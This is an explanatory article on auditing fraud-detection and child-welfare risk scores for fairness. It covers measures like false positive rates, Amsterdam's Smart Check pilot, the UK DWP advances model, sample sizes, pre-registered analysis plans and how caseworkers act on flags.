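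Dutch law sets no pass mark such as a ratio of 0.80. Weerts explains that an agency must justify a difference by showing that its aim is legitimate and that the system is suitable, necessary and proportionate. The system is suitable if it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary if no reasonable alternative does less harm. An alternative may count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. This test takes more work than checking a ratio but, unlike a pass mark, it requires the agency to look for a better system.

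### Adjusting for income

An agency often responds to a gap between groups by arguing that the groups differ in some relevant way. Auditors can test this by comparing people who are alike in that respect. Suppose the city's score gives points for irregular income, because people whose wages change every month have more to report and make more mistakes. Auditors can then compare members of each group whose incomes are similarly irregular.

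| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 280 of 1,600 flagged (17.5%) | 280 of 1,600 flagged (17.5%) |
| Steady income | 320 of 6,400 flagged (5%) | 20 of 400 flagged (5%) |
| Everyone | 600 of 8,000 flagged (7.5%) | 300 of 2,000 flagged (15%) |

Overall, the impact ratio is 2.0. Among people with the same type of income it is 1.0, so income accounts for the whole gap.

Accounting for a gap does not justify it. The adjusted ratio depends only on whom the city flags, so it would also be 1.0 if irregular earners made no more mistakes than anyone else. The city still has to show that they make more. In this example, 11.7% of irregular earners' claims could be incorrect, compared with 3.3% of the others, which is consistent with the base rates of both groups. Irregular earners would then both make errors and be flagged 3.5 times as often as the others. That would be a good reason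 to adjust for income, because the city has to check monthly earnings before it pays a benefit.

Adjusting for a factor hides discrimination if the factor itself results from unfair treatment. Suppose the city adjusts for the number of earlier investigations instead. If its caseworkers used to single out group B, people in that group will have more investigations on file, and the adjustment will make new flags that stem from the old discrimination look justified. Income can raise a similar problem if employers give people in group B only temporary contracts because of their origin, since a score that uses income will then reflect that disadvantage. The city did not cause the inequality, but it would still have to justify using income, as the Dutch probation service had to with OXREC.

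Even if the city has a good justification, it should look for a less harmful way to prevent the errors. It could get monthly wages from the tax administration, or explain the reporting rules to irregular earners before they apply. One professional Weerts interviewed recommended clearer information for groups that often submit the wrong details, which would reduce both errors and investigations.

Adjusting can also reveal a gap that equal overall rates hide. If the city flags 10% of both groups but group B has far fewer irregular earners, the city must be flagging some people in group B more often than comparable people in group A. Auditors should therefore publish the results with and without the adjustment, and give the agency's reason for each factor.

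A false positive rate is already an adjusted figure because it compares only people whose claims were correct. It therefore depends on how well the agency can tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose a fairness measure for a new welfare score and corrected the score to meet it, but still could not defend the result. The city began designing the score, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to make the first selection, so that there would be fewer investigations and more of them would be justified. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's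 *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, made the decision.

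Amsterdam judged fairness by the "false positive share", the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group (FP / all), because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong, or 1 minus precision) because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on several measures.

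| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, while a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city's measure, the false positive share, also understated the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. The non-Dutch figure is 1.3 times the Dutch one for the false positive share, but 1.7 times for the false positive rate. The ratios differ because the total used for the false positive share includes applicants who needed investigating, who could not be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in these data needed investigating.

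If the harm is a wrongful investigation, the false positive rate fits better, but the false positive share is much easier to calculate. A city can calculate the share by finding out which of the people it flagged had correct claims, whereas the rate also requires knowing how many of the others did. The two measures are close when base rates are low. In Lena's city, the shares are 4.5% and 9%, and the rates are 4.7% and 10%.

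The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured errors in its caseworkers' selections, which few agencies do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

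It then corrected the model by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose staff had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each non-Western problem case as 0.83 and each Western one as 1.25 gives 50 in both groups. The weights are swapped for cases without problems, so these also add up to 50 in each group. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate non-Western applicants with problems.

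The correction almost equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

The proofs rule out fully meeting certain combinations of fairness conditions, but a model with better data could narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the proofs when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed and argues that reducing one gap will always increase another.

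### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pattern reversed.

| | Nationality: more often wrongly flagged | Sex: more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, on past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, on past applications | About equal | Men |
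| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists also found that the model more often wrongly flagged applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

The sources disagree about how well the pilot went. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. It suspects the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to tell which account of the performance is right without the evaluation's counts. The model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there were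 no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

Both accounts of the model's bias could be right. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The journalists could therefore report a reversal while the city's evaluators could not say whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports also relied on the city to run its tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

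In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and could not be certain that it met this condition. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months for testing. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

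Some people had objected to more than the model's errors. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, told the city to stop in March 2022 because it considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other traits from the model but carried on. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality would not protect groups such as women with a migration background. In November 2023 he too recommended stopping, partly because the city had not shown that it needed the algorithm.

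The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the project as "out of use". It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and does not mention the pilot's results.

### Who should choose the measure

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's council, thought that the city's many procedures had obscured political questions such as what bias is and what kind of profiling is justified. She said those questions are "something you cannot put into a checkbox". The calculations partly support her, since no formula can determine whether sparing 100 people a needless investigation is worth missing 20 incorrect claims, or whether the city should be searching for fraud at all. De Zwart would rather see software that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

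Weerts agrees that numbers cannot show whether a difference is justified. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she suggests that money might be better spent on preventing fraud than on an expensive algorithm, although she thinks a carefully built one could be acceptable in some cases.

An agency that rejects every fairness measure still has to select people somehow. When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it returned to caseworkers, whose selections had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared in June 2025. The alderman's decision was still reasonable, since the city had no proof that the model was better. But the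 city should hold its caseworkers to the same standard, since it can measure their errors in the same way.

The agency therefore has to choose a measure and defend it, and elected politicians should approve the choice. Several of the data professionals Weerts interviewed said that such decisions should not be left to them. The politicians should give their approval before anyone has seen the results, and it should cover the harm, the measure, the comparison group, any adjustments and how large a gap would justify stopping the system. Otherwise, an agency with five measures to choose from can publish the one that makes it look best. Auditors can limit that risk by publishing the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each group, so that anyone can calculate a different measure.

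## Choosing the cases, the outcome records and the sample size

Even published counts will mislead if the records behind them are wrong. Usually the problem is that an agency learns whether claims were correct only for the people it investigates, so its list of incorrect claims partly reflects whom it chose to investigate. Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups, C and D, and checks one twice as often as the other.

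| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 500 | 500 |
| People checked at random | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incorrect claims found | 50 | 100 |
| Found, as a share of the group | 0.5% | 1% |
| Found, as a share of checks | 5% | 5% |

An auditor who divides the recorded cases by the size of each group will conclude that group D's rate is twice as high. Dividing by the number of checks gives the correct rate, 5% for both groups.

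If its makers marked every unchecked claim as correct, a model trained on these records would also learn that group D is twice as risky as group C. If the agency then divided next year's 3,000 checks in proportion to the recorded cases, it would again check 1,000 people in group C and find 50 incorrect claims, and check 2,000 in group D and find 100. Each year's records would seem to confirm the previous year's, so the imbalance would continue.

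Dividing by checks works here only because the agency picked people at random within each group. Suppose it had used tip-offs to choose the 1,000 people in group C and found 200 incorrect claims. Group C's rate per check would be 20%, four times group D's, but that would only mean the tip-offs were good.

This problem does not affect selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes. Precision requires outcomes only for people the system flagged, but false positive rates, false negative rates and base rates also require outcomes for people who were not flagged.

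### What a random control sample repairs

An agency can learn about unflagged people by checking some of them at random. The improved score in Lena Novak's city flags 900 claimants, and the city has staff for 1,200 investigations a year. It could use the other 300 for a control sample of 150 unflagged people from group A and 150 from group B.

Suppose investigators find 3 incorrect claims in group A's sample and 7 in group B's. Group A has 7,400 unflagged claimants, so the score probably missed about 3/150 × 7,400 = 148 incorrect claims there. For group B, the estimate is 7/150 × 1,700, or about 79. Both are close to the true numbers, 160 and 80, which a real city would not know.

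But three cases are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For group A, it runs from about 30 to 420 missed claims, so the false negative rate could be from 11% to 64%. Five years of such samples would narrow this to roughly 27% to 52%, as long as the city kept the same score and threshold.

Of the 300 people investigated for the control sample, 290 had done nothing wrong, and the city would probably have found more than ten incorrect claims by investigating the people with the 300 next-highest scores instead. The city can reduce the harm to people in the sample by continuing their payments during the check. But it has to check them as thoroughly as everyone else, and investigators should not know which cases the software flagged.

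Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides its model's ratings from staff in this way. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. Since May 2022 the department has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An official then approves or refuses each flagged request. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that officials also get randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk, without knowing which requests it flagged.

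The department calculates from this sample that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at identifying fraudulent requests. The ratio does not show how often a flag is right. It could mean that officials refuse 2% of random requests and about 6% of flagged ones, or 20% of random requests and 58% of flagged ones.

The calculation is also unclear. The department describes a comparison sample of half high-risk and half low-risk requests. The high-risk half is as likely to be fraudulent as the flagged requests, so the flagged requests' fraud rate could be at most twice that of the whole sample. A ratio of 2.9 makes sense only if the analysts reweighted the sample or compared the flagged requests with something else, such as the low-risk half alone. Publishing the two underlying rates would clear up both points.

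The department also has not learned from the control sample how common fraud is. Its top official, Schofield (2025), told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no formal programme of random checks on advances and so cannot give precise figures. It infers from its wider statistics that fraud cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £800 million in advances.

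### When "fraud" means suspicion

A control sample is only useful if investigators record the right result. The DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and "there is a suspicion of fraudulent intent", according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The DWP estimates that in 2025–26 it overpaid £6.8 billion because of fraud, £2.0 billion because of claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion because of official mistakes.

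Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 in each group have made the same kind of mistake. If officials suspect intent in 10 of these cases in the first group and 30 in the second, the model's precision, measured against their records, is 10% for the first group and 30% for the second. An auditor who takes the records as the truth would conclude that the model works better on the group that officials distrust more.

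About £1 billion of the estimated fraud involves people whom the department believes to be living with an undeclared partner. Neil Couling, who leads the department's work on fraud, called this judgement subjective and contested at a hearing in December 2025 (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). He said that no data can prove that two people live as a couple, but the department has developed a model to find such couples.

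Agencies can also get the law wrong. The department admitted at the same hearing that it had given staff incorrect guidance on averaging carers' earnings since 2015. It estimated that this affected about 26,000 people, and it may have to review 200,000 cases to find them. Until it finds them, an audit that relies on these records will count some debts that carers never owed as correctly detected errors.

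The National Audit Office also disputes how the department classifies some claimants' failure to declare income from other benefits. The department sometimes records this as a claimant error, even though it pays those benefits itself. The auditors would call it an official error. These errors led to £62 million in overpayments in 2025–26.

Results also depend on how thoroughly investigators check each case. After the pandemic, the department reviewed claims it had paid under looser controls, and Couling was puzzled that staff found so little fraud. The analysts who produce the official fraud statistics told him that their checks were much more detailed, so the department adopted their method for its targeted case reviews.

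In 2024–25, 20% of these reviews found an incorrect claim, fewer than the 24% the department had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Couling explained that the 24% included every error, even of a penny, while the reviews looked for large errors and at first checked only part of each claim. Hit rates are therefore comparable only if the checks were equally thorough and counted the same kinds of errors.

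### People, answers and months left out

Some people leave no record, like the jobseekers over 55 who were absent from Barcelona's data. British claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in benefits in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes. The department publishes this figure separately from its fraud and error statistics, which count underpayments only if officials caused them. Neither the figure nor the statistics include people who never claim.

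Other people are in the data, but without the details an audit needs. The DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional equality questions and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give a usable answer. Too few of the people flagged by the advances model did so, and the department tested only one protected characteristic, age, which it could work out from dates of birth.

The 70% rule prevents weak conclusions, but it also stops the department from examining a characteristic if flagged people are reluctant to disclose it. The department could instead have published the range of possible results, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

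An earlier internal analysis found statistically significant disparities related to disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The 2025 assessment covers reported illness and couple claims, which the department warns cannot be used as proxies for protected characteristics.

The 2025 assessment covers the full year from April 2024 to March 2025, which is sensible because students and seasonal workers claim at different times. But the department announced in the same document that it would retrain the model, so the results apply to a version it already planned to replace. The analysts counted only one randomly chosen request per claimant, which avoids the repeated entries that weakened the Barcelona study but hides whether the model keeps flagging the same people.

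### The results for the advances model

The department reports two ratios for each group. One compares how often the model referred requests to an official, and the other compares how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that the official refused the advance. The department did not publish the share of referrals that were correct, so readers cannot tell directly how often the model referred legitimate requests.

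That number can be estimated. If the model refers a group R times as often as the comparison group, its referrals are r times as likely to be correct, and a share P of the comparison group's referrals are correct, then:

ratio of wrongful referrals = R × (1 − r × P) / (1 − P)

The last two columns use this formula, with P at 10% and at 40%, to compare wrongful referrals as a share of all requests in each group.

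| Group | Compared with | Referred (R) | Referral correct (r) | Wrongly referred, P = 10% | Wrongly referred, P = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 53 | 75 |
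| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The department treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, however far from 1 they are. By that rule, the model's result for couples is good. But a referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple as for a single person. If more than about 21% of single people's referrals were correct, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single people, even though it referred couples less often overall.

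The department also accepts the result for the youngest claimants, because officials refused more of their referred requests. But under both assumptions, the model wrongly referred them about one and a half times as often as claimants aged 35 to 44.

People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data, so their ratio is imprecise, but the difference is statistically significant. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of their requests, so dividing 100% by the ratio of 49.24 shows that it referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44.

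The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, while promising to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

### From fairness to effectiveness

At the hearing, Couling told MPs that he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". A letter from the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) to the committee, dated 10 July 2026, uses the new name. Couling argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by falsely claiming to be disabled to get more money, so a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people.

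This is a real problem when an agency takes people's characteristics from the claims it is checking. But auditors can largely avoid it by comparing false positive rates, which only uncaught fraudsters distort. Couling's example also doesn't match the advances model, which referred people with a reported illness far less often than others.

He also had an explanation for the high referral rates among older people and foreign nationals. He said pensioners and people from abroad normally can't get Universal Credit, and the model also flags the exceptions, such as a pensioner with a younger partner. When Sarah Olney, an MP on the committee, pointed out that the disparity began at age 45, he replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. These mixed-age couples may account for some of the gap, but the model referred couples less often than single people, so they would have to be a small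 minority of couples that it flagged very often. The department could check by repeating the analysis without them.

The IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reports that it was assured, on the basis of classified information from the department, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That would rule out nationality as an input, but it does not explain why the model referred foreign nationals 2.27 times as often, since the model could use other traits that correlate with nationality.

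Against these disparities, the model has saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused. The department attributes most of the fall in advances fraud to its other controls. Trendall reports that the department withheld information in 17 fields of the model's entry in the government's transparency register because it said the information could help fraudsters.

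In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no figures and replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to an official for a decision. An auditor should therefore ask about every check that a model triggers, whatever the agency calls it.

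### How many people an audit needs

Even with perfect records, an audit of too few people will miss real differences. To compare two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, auditors need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 means the audit has at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 means it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which is called its power. For rates of 10% and 8%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people in each group. Rates of 10% and 5% require about 430 per group, and rates of 10% and 9% require about 13,500.

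With 500 people in each group, an audit has about 20% power to detect a difference between selection rates of 10% and 8%. About four out of five such audits would find no significant difference, even though the system selects one group more often.

The sample size, n, includes only the people used to calculate the measure. An audit of precision can use only the people the system flagged, so a model that has scored a million people may still provide too few cases to assess a small group.

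Ferrara proposes that auditors calculate the smallest disparity they could detect for a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone" in which the data cannot show unfairness. For example, with 200 people in each group, an audit can reliably detect a difference between rates of 10% and 20%, but not a much smaller one. His method uses a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian statistics for small ones.

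### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Auditors use a significance test to check whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference. To find evidence of equal treatment, they have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. The table uses a margin of two percentage points in either direction.

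| People in each group | Selection rates | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% and 8% | 2.0 (−1.5 to 5.5) | No | Unknown |
| 10,000 | 10% and 9.5% | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.3) | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 10% and 9.5% | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Yes | Yes |

The audit of 500 people per group cannot rule out a gap of more than five points, so it is not evidence of fairness. The audit of 100,000 finds a statistically significant difference, but one too small to matter by the agreed standard. The acceptable margin should depend on the harm involved. A two-point gap may be tolerable if the result is a request for one more document, but not if it is a stopped payment.

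The DWP described its result for nationality inconsistently. The likelihood of a correct referral was 0.97 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and the difference was not significant. The department's results section calls the two likelihoods "equivalent", but its overall assessment calls the likelihood for non-UK nationals "reduced". The department treats ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as too small to be notable, but it applies that range only to the estimate and publishes no intervals. An interval from 0.92 to 1.02 would support "equivalent", but one from 0.70 to 1.34 would support neither word because it includes 1 and extends beyond the department's range in both directions.

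Testing many groups, by contrast, can produce false alarms. If a system treats everyone equally and auditors run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). An agency could then dismiss a real disparity as a false alarm.

### One model, 28 evaluations

In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern examined how much an auditor's choices can change a fairness result. They used US census data to train models to predict which low-income people under 65 had public health insurance. Their fairness score was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. It ranged from 0 for equal rates to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

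They then kept the model and the fairness measure the same and varied three choices in the evaluation:

- whether to compare each racial group separately or merge all minorities into one group
- whether to leave out small groups
- which of seven populations to use, such as everyone, only Los Angeles, only San Francisco, or everyone except non-citizens

This makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate one model. The researchers found that scores for the same model could differ vastly, so someone could make a discriminatory model look fair by picking a convenient evaluation, which they call "fairness hacking".

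Merging groups can hide a large gap between them. Suppose that, among people with correct claims, a system has a false positive rate of 5% for the majority, 6% for a minority of 9,000 people and 15% for another minority of 1,000 people. If the auditor compares each minority with the majority, the largest gap is 10 percentage points. If the auditor merges the minorities, their joint rate is 6.9% and the gap shrinks to 1.9 points. If the auditor leaves out the smallest group, the gap is one point. The DWP's category of "non-UK nationals" combines every foreign nationality, so one nationality could have a much higher ratio than the category's 2.27.

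Simson and colleagues recommend calculating the results for every plausible combination of choices, called a multiverse analysis. Publishing all 28 scores would expose an auditor who had picked the best one. But some scores deserve more weight than others, because data from Los Angeles alone suit a programme that runs only there, not a national one. Auditors should still choose and justify one main analysis, and use the others to show how far the verdict depends on that choice. The study used public census data, so scores based on an agency's own records may vary more or less.

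### Writing the plan before seeing the results

Even if politicians have approved the fairness measure in advance, auditors can pick convenient cases, groups or periods. To prevent this, they can write a full analysis plan before they see any outcomes and file a dated copy with someone outside the agency, such as the audit office. They may change the plan if the data are unusable, but they have to report each change and the reason for it. They can also follow up unexpected findings, as long as they label that work as additional analysis.

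The DWP has a good opportunity to do this. In November 2026 it was testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for targeted case reviews, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A plan for that test could specify:

- Cases: every claim the model scores in a stated period, plus a random sample that staff check whatever the score
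- Outcome: an overpayment above a stated amount, with suspected fraud, claimant error and official error recorded separately
- Groups: which ones to compare, when to merge them, and what to do if people have not answered the equality questions
- Main comparison: how often the model selects people whose claims are correct
- Size: how many such people each group needs, given the smallest gap that matters
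- Decision: what the department will do if the gap is too large, or if the interval is too wide to tell

Much of the control sample may already exist. Each year, the department checks a random sample of benefit claims in detail for its official statistics, normally about 20,000 cases. It could run the new model on the Universal Credit claims in that sample without acting on the scores. It would then have an outcome from the same detailed check for every claim, whether or not the model would have selected it.

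Small groups would remain a problem. Even if all 20,000 cases were Universal Credit claims, a group that makes up 1% of claimants would have only 200 people in the sample. If the model selected 8% of everyone else, it would have to select at least about 15% of that group for an audit to reliably detect the disparity. The department would have to combine several years of samples to detect a smaller disparity.

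## Following the score to the official and the person affected

Even a carefully planned audit of a model's selections ends before an official acts on them. Suppose software flags 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 40 of the 100 in each group have incorrect claims. One caseworker refuses everyone flagged. Another reads every file and refuses only the incorrect claims. A third reads the files from group A but trusts the flags on group B, so she refuses 40 people in group A and 100 in group B. An audit of the scores would give the same result for all three caseworkers.

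Officials use scores selectively. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how Virginia judges used risk scores in sentencing. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the economists' warning that reducing bias in the scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use". In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) wants audits of anti-fraud tools to cover how staff use them as well as the model's accuracy.

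### Tracing what happens after a flag

| Step | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log each score, decision and time | How often and how quickly officials agree with the software | What they would have decided without it |
| Compare override rates by group | Whether officials depart from the software more often for some groups | Whether the overrides were right |
| Observe and interview staff | How officials use the score, and why | How common this is |
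| Compare cases just above and below the threshold | How much a flag changes decisions near the threshold | Its effect on people with much higher or lower scores |
| Follow appeals, delays and repayments | What a flag cost people, and which decisions the agency reversed | Errors that nobody appealed |

The log should record the time of each decision, which can expose rubber-stamping. A clerk who approves 400 repayment demands in 20 minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each. The log should also show when officials investigate someone the software did not flag.

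Auditors can learn more from override rates if they know how many flags were wrong. The improved score in Lena Novak's city flags 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, and 60% of the flags in each group are wrong, so caseworkers should clear 360 people in group A and 180 in group B. Suppose they clear only 300 and 90. Even if everyone they cleared had a correct claim, they wrongly refused at least 60 people in group A and 90 in group B, or 17% and 50% of those wrongly flagged. A real city would have to estimate these error rates by having someone reread a random sample of files without seeing the score.

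An auditor who watches officials work can find pressures that the records do not show. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch benefits tool. According to its entry in the algorithm register, caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report for quality assurance staff. An auditor could check this by sitting with caseworkers for a week, though some will work more carefully when watched.

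The threshold comparison comes closest to an experiment. Suppose caseworkers refuse 8 of 400 claims that score 59 or 60, and 48 of 400 that score 61 or 62. The claims are almost alike, so the flag probably accounts for most of the difference between 2% and 12%. The 40 extra refusals may still be correct, because an investigation can find mistakes that nobody looked for in the other claims. The comparison fails if staff can re-enter data to push a score below the threshold. An unusually high number of scores of exactly 60 would suggest that they are doing this.

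Successful appeals show the minimum number of errors. If 50 of 1,000 refused people appeal and 40 win, the agency made at least 40 wrong decisions. The 950 who didn't appeal may have accepted a correct refusal or failed to understand the letter, so auditors should reread some of their files.

### What a check costs someone who is cleared

An agency may count a case as harmless once it has cleared the person, even though that person may have gone weeks without money, handed over bank statements or had an investigator search their bedroom for signs of a live-in partner, such as a second toothbrush.

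Suppose the city wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups and stops their payments until it clears them. This takes one week for each person in group A and five weeks for each person in group B, whose documents need translating. The two groups can have identical selection and error rates, yet people in group A go without payments for a combined 100 weeks and people in group B for 500. Those who borrowed to pay rent while they waited still owe interest after they are cleared.

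Auditors should record how long each payment stopped, what the agency demanded and whether it visited the person's home. If the agency cancels a debt, they should check how much the person had already repaid and when the refund arrived. Agencies rarely record evictions or loans that follow a stopped payment, so auditors will have to ask a sample of the people affected about them.

In child protection, both kinds of error can do severe harm. An investigation can traumatize a family even if it finds nothing, and a missed case can lead to a child's death.

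### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Two earlier studies of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence on how officials handle a faulty score. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most families reported to them. The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool used public records to predict whether a child would enter foster care or be reported again. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

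A technical fault gave the software wrong values for some inputs, often zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether staff noticed. Showing them wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. The study compared the score on the screen with the score the model should have produced for 11,802 reports.

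Staff investigated 66% of the families labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff did take the tool into account, as investigations of families who qualified for the label rose from 58% to 71% after its launch, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

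Staff caught some of the errors, but they still investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken label. Some of those calls would have justified a visit anyway, so this figure does not measure how many families the label harmed.

The conditions were also favourable, because staff heard the details of the call, could look up the correct records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Most of the errors were small. Dutch probation officers had less reason to question a score, because their training compared their own judgement to a coin toss. The study also counts a score as wrong only if the model should not have produced it, so it does not show that staff can spot a fault in the model.

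### How overrides changed the racial gap

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares what Allegheny's staff decided with what would have happened if the county had investigated every family the tool rated high-risk.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
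|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

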